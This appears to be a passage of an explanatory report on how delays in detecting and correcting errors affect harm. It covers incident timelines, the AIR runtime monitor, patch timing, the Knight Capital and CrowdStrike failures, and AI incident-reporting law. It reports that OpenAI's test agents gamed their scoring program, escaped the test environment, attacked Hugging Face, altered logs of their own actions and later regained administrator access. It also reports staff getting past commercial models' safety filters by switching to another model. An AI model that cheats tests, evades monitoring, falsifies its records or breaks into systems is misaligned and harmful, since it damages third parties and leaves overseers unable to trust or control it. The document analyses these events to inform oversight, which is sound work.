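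According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The break-in had been over for a week when OpenAI learned what its agents had done. A faster response to the 19 July alert would have made no difference to Hugging Face, though it could have limited what the agents were still doing inside OpenAI's network.

OpenAI admits that, with hindsight, some of the earlier signals could have led it to respond sooner. By 27 June its staff had already traced the alert to agents using the test environment in unintended ways. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries systematically record near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. Such a record might have let one person see the observations from May, June and early July together. When OpenAI restarted the tests, the leaders responsible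 for handling incidents did not know how significant the agents' messages were.

The correction of 5 and 6 July fixed the software but not the agents' behavior, and they found another way out a day after the tests resumed. These agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the unintended messages and internet access were still possible. OpenAI also found that cheating had increased during the training runs behind the incident. The model may therefore have learned this behavior from the faulty environment, and repairing the environment could not remove it. If so, each week of delay in May and June made the correction harder as well as later.

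The number of agents made a human response more difficult. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages, and that 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Once one agent had found a way into Hugging Face's systems, hundreds of others were using it within hours. According to SecurityBrief UK, Hugging Face later had to examine more than 17,000 recorded events, or about four a minute if spread evenly over three days.

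Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company used AI to detect and reconstruct the intrusion. When its staff first asked leading commercial models for help, the models' safety filters blocked analysis of the attack. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that they switched to GLM, an open-weight model from China. The filters were meant to prevent attacks but hindered the response to this one, and the staff avoided them by using a model whose developer could not control their copy.

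Withdrawing the models took OpenAI longer than stopping the tests. It reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, but it then found one more version and shut that down on 29 July. The earlier agents had also left material behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found this material and used it to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems.

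The reported delay was much longer for an intrusion into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent gained access on 18 June 2026, and the Australian government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. OpenAI became aware of it in August, between 10 and 40 days before the government did. During that time, the government could look for damage only if it had noticed the intrusion itself, which is one reason for legal duties to notify.

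### Automatic responses measured in seconds

If agents act too quickly for people to stop them, software could respond instead. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's work after each step, using rules that people have written in plain English. Under one rule, whenever the agent runs code, the system checks whether it has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If so, the system tells the agent to delete the copy and look for other exposed files. AIR then ends the task and has the agent write a new rule to block similar plans before the agent acts on them.

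Xiao and colleagues timed three stages. *Check time* runs from when a rule applies until AIR flags an incident. *Response time* covers containing the damage and restoring a safe state, and *eradication time* covers writing the new rule. The table gives average times in seconds, next to the time the agent took for its own work.

| Agent | Own work | Check | Response | Eradication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
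| Writes and runs code | 10.2 | 6.9 | 10.5 | 49.3 |
| Controls a robot in a simulated home | 20.8 | 8.6 | 22.2 | 94.0 |
| Uses a web browser | 74.3 | 11.7 | 25.9 | 36.3 |

AIR took 17 to 38 seconds from the start of the check to the end of the response. If a person took 15 minutes to answer an alert, the coding agent could complete almost 90 such tasks in that time.

AIR detected 729 of the 757 incidents in the main tests, or 96%. Of the 28 it missed, 25 involved flawed or biased code, which is harder to recognise than a deleted file. Xiao and colleagues think the agent had not produced the flaw in some of these cases. AIR raised no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks, though the browser agent completed only eight of its 35 tasks. The checks made harmless tasks take 40% to 44% longer.

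Incidents were often detected too late to undo the damage. In 18 of the 25 kinds of incident tested with the coding agent, nothing could be restored because, for example, the agent had already deleted a file or posted it online. Those 18 kinds made up 445 of its 567 incidents. AIR could still write a rule to prevent a repeat, but responding within seconds did not reverse the original harm.

These times cannot be compared with the 30 days that Anthropic needed for its misdirected requests or OpenAI's 55 days from the first sighting. Xiao and colleagues timed AIR from the moment the agent did something that an existing rule covered. They had written the rules by hand, using descriptions of the same kinds of incident that they then tested. Their times therefore exclude the time needed to think of a fault and write a rule for it, whereas most of Anthropic's delay came from faults that nobody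 had thought to test for. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, detection fell to 85% for the coding agent. Xiao and colleagues also warn against comparing their results with the times that security teams report, which cover whole breaches and often run to days or months.

On 27 June, OpenAI staff had already received the alert and traced it, so they did not need to invent a rule. The delay came from their decision to let the test continue. An automatic system could have stopped the agents without waiting for that decision, but only if OpenAI had left it on. OpenAI's usual review software flagged many of the dangerous actions when the company later ran it on records of the attack.

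AIR also relies on the agent to judge whether it has caused an incident. That may work for an agent that makes honest mistakes, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool the program that scored their test, and according to Forlini, some altered the records of their own actions. A separate model with its own access to the logs would be a safer judge.

### How fast is fast enough?

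Car engineers compare the speed of a response with the time available. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, uses a *fault-tolerant time interval*. This is the shortest time between a fault and a possible dangerous event if no safety mechanism acts. The design is adequate only if

detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval

Suppose a fault can make a car accelerate by itself, and tests show that this becomes dangerous after half a second. If the car's electronics detect the fault in 0.1 seconds and cut the power in another 0.2, they have 0.2 seconds to spare. If detection took 0.4 seconds, they would cut the power too late, and even halving the time needed to cut it would only just meet the limit.

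At OpenAI, the agents reached the internet by their new route on 8 July and attacked Hugging Face on 11 July, so OpenAI had about three days to stop them before the attack. It took 12 days to make the connection and stop the tests. It would have had to act four times as fast to stop the agents by the time the attack began.

The interval for correcting an agent's mistake depends on what its tools can do. If an agent drafts letters for a person to send, there may be hours to catch a mistake. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file, it is too late to correct the mistake, so the check has to come before the action, as it does with the rules that AIR writes after an incident. Engineers can measure how quickly a car becomes dangerous, but nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose agent might do with internet access. A company can therefore calculate a reliable interval only if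 it restricts the agent's tools.

A company can also lengthen the time between an error and the harm it causes, instead of responding faster. If an agent's payments wait an hour before leaving the bank, a reviewer who needs 20 minutes to respond can stop a wrong one.

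## When does disclosure or a hasty fix add to the harm?

An hour's delay can stop an agent from making a wrong payment, but the same delay with a security flaw can help attackers, who may learn of the flaw before users can fix it. A hasty fix can also do more damage than the original fault.

### Telling the supplier first

A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that an attacker can use, for instance to read private files or take over a machine. It does harm only after someone finds and uses it, whereas the faulty benefits program wrongly cut payments whether or not anyone had noticed. A vulnerability's hazard rate can therefore stay close to zero for years and then jump when the flaw becomes public.

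Many researchers try to prevent this jump through *coordinated disclosure*. They report a vulnerability privately to the software's supplier, which prepares a *patch*, a small update that removes the flaw. They publish the details when the patch is ready or when an agreed period, often about 90 days, ends, whichever comes first. Without a deadline, the supplier could keep postponing the work.

The correction delay for a software flaw consists of the supplier's time to write the patch and each user's time to install it. Keeping the flaw secret gives some protection while the supplier works, but very little once the patch is released, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find out what changed.

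Suppose that a researcher finds a flaw in a program that 1,000 organisations use. A few attackers already know about it and break into two organisations a week. The supplier needs ten weeks to write a patch, which everyone installs immediately. If the researcher keeps the flaw secret until then, there are about 20 break-ins. Suppose instead that the researcher publishes the flaw on the first day and advises organisations to switch off the affected feature. Four in five do so, but every attacker now knows about the flaw, and each of the other 200 organisations has a 5% chance of a break-in each week. About 80 of them suffer one within ten weeks. Publication would do less harm than secrecy only if at least 95% of organisations followed the advice, or if publicity led the supplier to finish the patch within two weeks.

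The case for publishing a flaw early is stronger if many attackers already know of it or the supplier will never fix it. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) examined 136 publicly listed vulnerabilities from 1999 to 2001 and found that 24 had no patch. In one of these 24 cases, an outside party published a flaw in an Oracle product with a workaround, while Oracle said nothing. In another, the team behind the FreeBSD operating system announced that it would drop a program unless someone fixed it within a month, and nobody did. In such cases, a warning may be the only protection users get.

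### Attacks before the patch

Around 2001, attacks on a flaw usually peaked long after its patch came out, according to research that Beattie and colleagues cite. Users who patched promptly could avoid most of these attacks.

Organizations now have much less time to install a patch before attacks begin. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the average time between a patch's release and the first attack as 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates it at minus seven days for 2025, so attacks began, on average, a week before the patch was released.

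The average time from patch to attack can be negative even if most attacks come after the patch. If attackers used nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth flaw 115 days before it, the average would be minus seven days. The average also leaves out the many flaws that nobody ever exploits. A quick patch still helps even when the first attacks come before it. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before patches came out in late July 2025, and three more exploited it afterwards, according to Help Net Security.

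Attackers are also exploiting more flaws. Rapid7, which sells security software, counted 146 newly published severe vulnerabilities with confirmed attacks in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

Meanwhile, patching has slowed. The American telecoms company Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations for its yearly report on data breaches. The organisations' median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43 in 2025, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. They fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier.

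These organisations may have fixed about as many flaws as in the previous year. SecurityWeek reports that the median organisation had 50% more of the listed flaws to fix than the year before. An organisation that had fixed 38 of 100 flaws would now have 150, and fixing 26% of them would mean fixing 39. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with an overall percentage.

### Deadlines for US agencies

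The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set up the government's list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, in 2021, according to its *BOD 26-04* (2026). According to Automox, which sells patching software, federal agencies used to have about two weeks to fix a flaw listed in the catalogue and 15 days to fix one in a system reachable from the internet.

In June 2026, CISA replaced both limits with deadlines that depend on the answers to four yes-or-no questions. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* lists all 16 combinations of answers.

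| Reachable from the internet? | Can attackers automate the attack? | Control gained | Deadline if not in the catalogue | Deadline if in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days, plus investigation |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
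| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, plus investigation |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, plus investigation |

Investigators check whether an attacker got in before the agency installed the patch, because a patch closes the way in but does not remove an intruder who is already inside.

The new deadlines are stricter for the most dangerous flaws and looser for many others. An agency that can fix only so many flaws each month should benefit from postponing the less urgent ones. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be common and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them, according to CyberScoop. Agencies have 180 days after the directive's release to comply fully, according to Ground News' *CISA Directive Revamps How Agencies Prioritize Vulnerable Systems*. That period ends on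 7 December 2026, so it is too early to say whether he is right.

EASA sets deadlines for aircraft using an estimated hazard rate and a risk budget. CISA's questions are only a rough substitute for a hazard rate, but an agency can answer them in minutes. Nobody could estimate with much confidence the weekly chance of an attack on each of thousands of flaws.

### When AI finds flaws in bulk

One reason CISA (2026) gave for the change is that AI may shorten the time between a patch and the first attack. Another is AI's effect on the number of vulnerabilities that people find, according to Inside Privacy, a legal blog.

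The evidence that AI-assisted discovery has outpaced repair is still indirect. Verizon's figures show repair falling behind in 2025, but they count flaws attackers used, whether or not AI found them. For the first time in almost 20 years of Verizon's reports, attackers broke in most often by exploiting a vulnerability. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that the researchers blamed this more on organisations' inability to keep up with patching than on AI's help to attackers, though new models will probably make the problem worse. A direct test would compare how many flaws AI systems report to suppliers with how many the suppliers fix.

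If discovery did outpace repair, disclosure periods could run out before patches were ready. Suppose a supplier can fix 60 flaws a month and AI tools start reporting 100. The backlog grows by 40 a month. If the supplier fixes flaws in the order they arrive, a flaw reported after four and a half months waits three months for its patch. For flaws reported later, a 90-day disclosure period ends before the patch is ready. A flaw reported after a year waits eight months.

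Researchers would then have to choose between publishing flaws that users cannot patch and keeping quiet about flaws that attackers may find with similar tools. Sorting the reports by severity would help, as it does for US agencies. AI systems could also write patches, but more of those patches will be faulty if people approve them without proper testing. The safest time to search for flaws in bulk is before a product's release, when no user is exposed and the supplier can delay the release until its engineers have fixed the flaws.

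### Knight Capital's attempted fix

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because its software, which followed fixed rules, bought and sold shares that no customer had ordered. The US markets regulator, the SEC, gives these details in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

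To prepare for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight's engineers wrote new code for the system that sent out orders and reused an old flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to each order). The flag had once activated a function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 engineers had moved the code that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and nobody had tested Power Peg since.

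Knight began copying the new code to its eight servers in stages on 27 July 2012, but a technician missed one of them and nobody checked the work. On that server the flag still activated Power Peg, which no longer stopped sending orders once a customer's order had been filled.

The first signal came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, before any of the losses, when Knight's system began sending staff e-mails that referred to the order system and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them.

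Over the next 45 minutes or so, the system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, losing an average of about $10 million a minute. The losses probably grew faster after Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. It was reasonable to suspect the new code, since it was the latest change. But orders kept arriving with the reused flag, and without the new code that flag activated Power Peg on those servers too. If the eight servers shared the orders equally, the number going to Power Peg could have risen eightfold.

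The engineers had rolled back the code but left the flag on incoming orders. The older code had been harmless only while no order carried the flag, so a safe rollback also had to remove the flag.

Disconnecting the system from the market would have stopped the losses without anyone having to find the cause. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do this. Disconnection would have had a downside, since the system handled at least 1% of US share trading, but at the average rate of loss, disconnecting after five minutes would have saved about $400 million.

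Software could have stopped the orders even sooner. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The firm ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning them. At that pace, the account would have passed its limit within a few seconds.

Knight had an earlier warning about its controls in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks used test data in live trading. According to the SEC, Knight fixed that specific problem without asking whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. It later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges over the 2012 losses (SEC, 2013).

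### CrowdStrike's protective update

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches customers' computers for signs of an attack. The software uses machine learning, but the update that failed on 19 July 2024 contained fixed pattern-matching rules. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. By then it had reached 8.5 million Windows devices, according to a Microsoft estimate reported by GeekWire.

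The fault had been in the software since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the rules could refer to 21 inputs, but the program on each computer supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to read it. The tests also used rules that accepted any value, and the tool that checked new rules wrongly treated all 21 inputs as present. When one of the July rules required a specific value, the program tried to read the 21st input beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

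CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages, beginning with its own staff, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The rule updates skipped these stages because they were meant to respond quickly to new kinds of attack. Four earlier updates of the same type had caused no trouble, which made the company more confident in its checks.

Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but could not repair the ones that had crashed. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*, people had to start each of those in safe mode and delete the faulty file by hand unless their administrators found a way to automate it. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of Windows computers running its software were back online by 24 July and about 99%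 by 29 July. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so the crashed ones recovered more slowly than the figures suggest.

Reaching 99% took almost 11 days, about 200 times as long as withdrawing the update. If computers received the update at a steady rate, withdrawing it in half the time would have spared about 4 million of them. Sending it first to 1% of computers and waiting an hour would have spared more than 8 million. The other 99% would have gone without the new protection for that hour, which usually matters little but could be serious during a fast-moving attack.

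The withdrawal also left the underlying fault in place. CrowdStrike limited the danger by changing its checking tool to reject rules that required a specific value for the 21st input, while its engineers worked on the program itself. They had written the correction by 25 July, and the company planned to release it for all affected versions by 9 August.

### When to install a patch

The owner of a computer can wait to see whether a new patch causes trouble for other people, but an attacker may break in during the wait. Beattie and colleagues advise installing the patch as soon as

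*F*(*t*) × *e*₁ + *e*₀ ≤ *B*(*t*) × *e*₂

*F*(*t*) is the chance that the patch is faulty and nobody has noticed by day *t*, and *B*(*t*) is the chance of a break-in by that day if the owner does not install the patch. The costs are *e*₀ for installing the patch, *e*₁ for recovering from a faulty one and *e*₂ for recovering from a break-in. *F* falls as other people try the patch, while *B* rises as more attackers learn of the flaw it is meant to fix.

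Beattie and colleagues surveyed 112 patches and found that suppliers later revised or withdrew 20 of them, or 18%. Half of those problems came to light within 17.5 days, but one took 500 days. Three of the 19 replacement patches were also faulty. New problems became noticeably rarer after ten days and again after 30, so Beattie and colleagues suggest these as good times to install a patch when the chance of a break-in is hard to estimate.

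They also claim that the total risk is lowest when the risk of a faulty patch equals the risk of a break-in, which is not true in general. Waiting another day is worthwhile only if it reduces the first risk by more than it increases the second. The table compares the two rules, assuming that 18% of patches are faulty, that half of the remaining faults come to light every 17.5 days, that a faulty patch and a break-in cost the same, and that installation is free.

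| Chance of a break-in per day | Day when the two risks are equal | Total risk on that day | Best day to install | Total risk on the best day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 39 | 7.7% | 51 | 7.4% |
| 0.3% | 24 | 13.9% | 24 | 13.9% |
| 1% | 12 | 22% | 0 | 18% |

The published rule is close to the best choice for systems that attackers rarely target. The owner of a heavily attacked system should install the patch at once, but following the rule would mean waiting 12 days. CISA's three-day deadline suits heavily attacked systems better, though agencies that follow it accept most of the risk of a faulty patch, because on the same assumptions only about 11% of faults would be discovered in three days.

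The survey is more than 20 years old, and suppliers may test their patches better now. Beattie and colleagues also admit in a footnote that waiting to apply patches would work much less well if everyone did it, because nobody would be trying them out.

### False alarms and delay

Someone watching a new release has a similar choice. If they stop it at the first odd reading, they will often stop a working release, but if they wait for more evidence, a faulty one can spread.

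In Halme and Koivunen's formula, allowing more frequent false alarms shortens the detection delay. With an average of 10,000 observations between false alarms and 0.05 units of information per observation, the delay is log(10,000) / 0.05, or about 184 observations. Allowing a false alarm every 1,000 observations reduces the delay to about 138, and every 100 reduces it to about 92.

Halving the delay therefore means a hundred times as many false alarms. This isn't worthwhile if each alarm leads engineers to rewrite working code, but it may be if an alarm only pauses a release for an hour. A company can set two thresholds, pausing the release on weak evidence but changing the program only on strong evidence.

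A fault as obvious as CrowdStrike's takes very few reports to detect. If one in every 1,000 hourly reports normally shows a crash, and a bad update crashes nearly all computers, an alarm that goes off falsely about once every 10,000 reports needs only two crash reports to detect the fault. If the update only raises an error rate from 1% to 2%, an alarm with the same false-alarm rate needs about 2,350 reports. A short trial on a few computers would have caught CrowdStrike's fault, but it would miss many subtler ones.

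### Moving quickly at lower risk

A quick response is safest when it is easy to reverse. If Knight had disconnected its system and then found nothing wrong, it could have reconnected it a few minutes later. Removing code from seven servers during live trading was much riskier, because the engineers did not yet know the cause. An organisation can stop a system faster if it agrees in advance who may do so and on what evidence.

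Staged release limits the damage from a faulty correction. CrowdStrike now tries new rules on a small group, then sends them to larger and larger groups, pausing between stages to watch for problems. It also lets customers choose when and where they receive the updates. Urgent corrections can use stages of minutes or hours instead of days.

A staged release gives warning of errors only if each stage puts the change to real use. Knight staged its release over several days, but the new trading program did not start until 1 August, so the earlier stages gave no warning of what would happen when orders with the reused flag reached the eighth server.

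A rollback also needs testing before anyone depends on it. Knight might have discovered that its old code was dangerous if it had tested it with orders that carried the flag. CrowdStrike's rollback worked, but computers that could not start were unable to receive it, so tests should also check whether a failed system can still accept a correction.

Such tests are harder for services that can never stop. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) reviews the security of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals, where operators have little time for testing. It recommends giving an AI system narrow permissions, isolating it from other systems, requiring human approval for some actions and preparing a way to roll it back. It also proposes judging such systems partly by the time between detecting a problem and containing it. These recommendations are based on a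 review of other research, not on trials. Still, narrow permissions would limit the damage from a bad correction as well as from the original fault.

The benefits office could have used the same approach when its engineers finished rewriting the wage calculation in week 40. With the automatic cuts suspended, they could have run the new program on a sample of payments and checked the results by hand. If the new program also got one payment in 100 wrong, a sample of 200 would have a 13% chance of containing no errors, and a sample of 500 would have a chance below 1%.

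## What deadlines does the law set for AI errors?

Several laws now set deadlines for AI errors. Almost all of these deadlines are for reporting an incident, so a company can meet them without fixing the fault.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed of these laws. Its strictest rules apply to *high-risk* AI systems, such as models that rank job applicants and AI that keeps machinery safe. The *provider* is the company that develops such a system, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it.

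These rules probably wouldn't cover the invented benefits office. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* reproduces the Act's definition, which requires an AI system to infer from its input how to produce its output. The benefits program only applies rules that people wrote. Robodebt and MiDAS did the same, so some of the best-documented errors might have faced no deadline even under a law like this one.

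| Duty | Time limit | What starts the clock | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: correct a high-risk system | "Immediately" | Reason to think that the system breaks the Act | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU: report a serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for some large-scale harms | Awareness of the incident, or earlier if the provider finds a likely causal link | August 2026, at least on paper |
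| EU: report a serious incident with one of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | Not stated | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| California: report a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Discovery of the incident | January 2026 |
| New York: report a critical safety incident | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred | January 2027 |

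### When the European clocks start

*Article 20*, in the European Commission's official online text of the Act, requires a provider to immediately bring a faulty system into line with the Act, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. The duty begins when the provider considers, or has reason to consider, that the system breaks the Act. This is close to the first signal, because a provider cannot postpone the duty by refusing to believe good evidence. The article gives no number of days, so lawyers could argue about whether a six-week repair was immediate.

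The duty to report has deadlines in days, but their starting point is easier to dispute. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established that its system caused the harm, or that this is reasonably likely. Even if it is still investigating, it must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. However, the Act defines a serious incident as one that an AI system led to, so a provider could argue that it was not aware of one until it had reason to blame its system. After a death, the provider must report immediately once it suspects that its system was the cause.

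A serious incident must also involve one of four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains that the harm can be indirect, as when a model misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. It counts breaches of fundamental rights law only if they significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale. A credit model that excluded everyone from certain neighborhoods would therefore qualify, while a single unfair loan refusal would not.

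The two-day limit applies to disruption of critical infrastructure and to *widespread infringements*, which harm people in several EU countries. Companies that run power, water or transport systems already report under other EU laws, one of which requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report a month later. Under the Commission's draft guidance, incidents involving AI systems in those sectors would need a separate report under the AI Act only if they violate fundamental rights, so the two-day limit would cover few infrastructure incidents.

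The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on serious AI incidents by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and accepted comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the EU amended the Act in 2026.

### What the 2026 amendment postponed

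That amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed most duties for high-risk systems, including the duty to correct. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up the bodies that supervise and check AI systems. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the postponed duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, education and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI used as a safety component in regulated products.

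The duty to report is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists it as in force since 2 August 2026.

In practice, the reporting duty may cover almost nothing before December 2027. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* also postpones the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Another clause exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this clause exempts nearly every high-risk system in use today from both reporting and correction, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A court might read the clause more narrowly, because it would be odd for a reporting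 duty to bind hardly anyone for 16 months.

### The most powerful general-purpose models

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty since August 2025. They must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, under a rule quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office became able to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information less than four weeks later, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

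OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission about their agents' break-ins before those incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Both views are possible under the four kinds of harm, because a break-in that injures nobody has to qualify as serious harm to property or as a breach of fundamental rights.

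California's SB 53 covers some events before they cause harm. Sidhu and colleagues list its four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve harm: death or injury from stolen model weights, death or injury from loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face altered records of their own actions during a test of hacking skill, not of deception, so the exclusion might not have applied. It would be harder to settle whether they materially increased catastrophic risk.

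New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, as amended, uses California's definition. Governor Kathy Hochul's office stated the 72-hour limit when she signed the law in December 2025, before the legislature amended it.

For Hugging Face, the starting point of a deadline would have mattered more than its length. A 15-day limit would have ended on 4 August, three weeks after the break-in, if it had started on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents with the attack. It would have ended on 12 July, in the middle of the attack, if it had started with the alert that staff traced on 27 June, and a month before the attack if it had started with the first sighting in late May. But nobody outside OpenAI had suffered any known harm in May and June, and the EU's definition does not include near misses.

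### An invented incident, hour by hour

Suppose that in 2028, after the postponed rules on recruitment take effect, a software company releases a new statistical model that ranks job applications, and employers in five EU countries use it. An update then makes the model reject nearly all applicants from one ethnic group. The table counts hours from the first signal of the error.

| Hour | Event | Duty to report | Duty to stop or correct |
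|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A recruiter notices the pattern | Probably none, while it is only a suspicion | Probably none |
| 48 | Her employer checks old applications and confirms it | The employer must tell the provider, within 24 hours on the draft guidance's reading, and then the authority | The employer must stop using the model |
| 72 | The employer tells the provider | The provider has at most 15 days to report | The provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the model immediately |
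| 96 | The provider finds the same pattern in the other four countries | This is probably a widespread infringement, so the limit falls to two days | As before |
| 120 | Engineers trace the pattern to the update | The provider must report at once | As before |
| 144 | The two-day limit ends | A first report is due, even if it is incomplete | As before |
| 312 | Seven days have passed since the report | None | The authorities must have taken appropriate measures |

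Article 26 of the Act requires deployers, including the employer, to suspend a system that they have reason to think presents a risk. The other employers have no such reason, and so no duty to suspend the system, until someone tells them about the risk.

If their copies of the model wrongly reject 300 applicants a day, they reject 900 between the first signal and hour 72. The provider can then prevent further wrongful rejections by disabling the model for every customer. If it instead leaves the model running while engineers work on a replacement, it could meet every reporting deadline while the model wrongly rejects another 3,000 applicants by hour 312. The provider would probably be in breach of Article 20, but that depends on what "immediately" means. Article 20 would not apply if this happened in October 2026, but laws against discrimination would.

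While investigating an error, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the model in a way that could hide the cause. The draft guidance lists software updates and changes to log files as possible alterations. The provider doesn't have to wait for permission, so a short notice at hour 72 would let the engineers start work. Keeping a copy of the faulty version and its logs would preserve the evidence.

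Neither article requires anyone to reconsider applicants the model has already rejected. Any remedy they have comes from other laws. The incident would not have to be reported in California or New York either, because it involves no catastrophic risk.

### Are short deadlines a good idea?

The Commission argues that reports give authorities enough warning to act in time. In the invented case, the authorities could warn employers in the other four countries even if the provider did not. An earlier report could also have helped the Australian government after the Medicare intrusion.

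A second argument for prompt reporting is that it puts outside pressure on a company. Sidhu and colleagues make this argument about public incident databases, and the face-analysis companies improved their products after a public audit. But reports under the new laws are mostly confidential, so any pressure has to come from the regulator. According to Mengesha and colleagues, EU bodies have no mandate to publish the reports or collect them in one place, and neither American law requires public disclosure.

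Regulators can also be slow. National authorities have seven days to act on a report about a high-risk system. But the AI Office supervises many systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. If a national authority asks it to act on one of these, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. If months pass before anyone acts, a two-day reporting deadline achieves little.

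Critics of the reporting rules object mainly that they are vague and duplicative. DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that undefined terms make it hard to build a reporting process, and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) expresses doubt that authorities can apply the threshold for a serious incident uniformly. Hickman, a lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026), points out that one incident can require reports under several EU laws, and that regulators in different countries may then open parallel proceedings over the same facts.

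Duplicate reports can take staff away from containment. The hypothetical provider has to report to authorities in five countries. If each report takes an engineer four hours, the reports take 20 hours of work in the two days when engineers are most needed. A company can reduce their workload by having someone else write the reports. The Act also allows an incomplete first report, which may contain little more than the product's name and a description of the harm. That is still enough to warn other users, so the lack of detail in a first report is a weak argument against a short deadline, as long as a full report follows.

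The risk of parallel proceedings is a stronger objection, because it gives companies a reason not to look for errors. If the deadline runs from when a provider becomes aware of an error, a provider that runs fewer checks has fewer deadlines to meet. The Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a regulator could still use it as a lead. The Act's other safeguard is a duty to monitor high-risk systems after release. As Mengesha and colleagues note, the Act does not specify how to analyse the data, so a provider could collect complaints for months without running the comparison that would reveal the error.

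## How strong is the evidence that delay determines harm?

The best-documented errors lasted from four days to more than a decade. In the table, time to repair is the period from when an error was stopped or corrected until people got back what they had lost.

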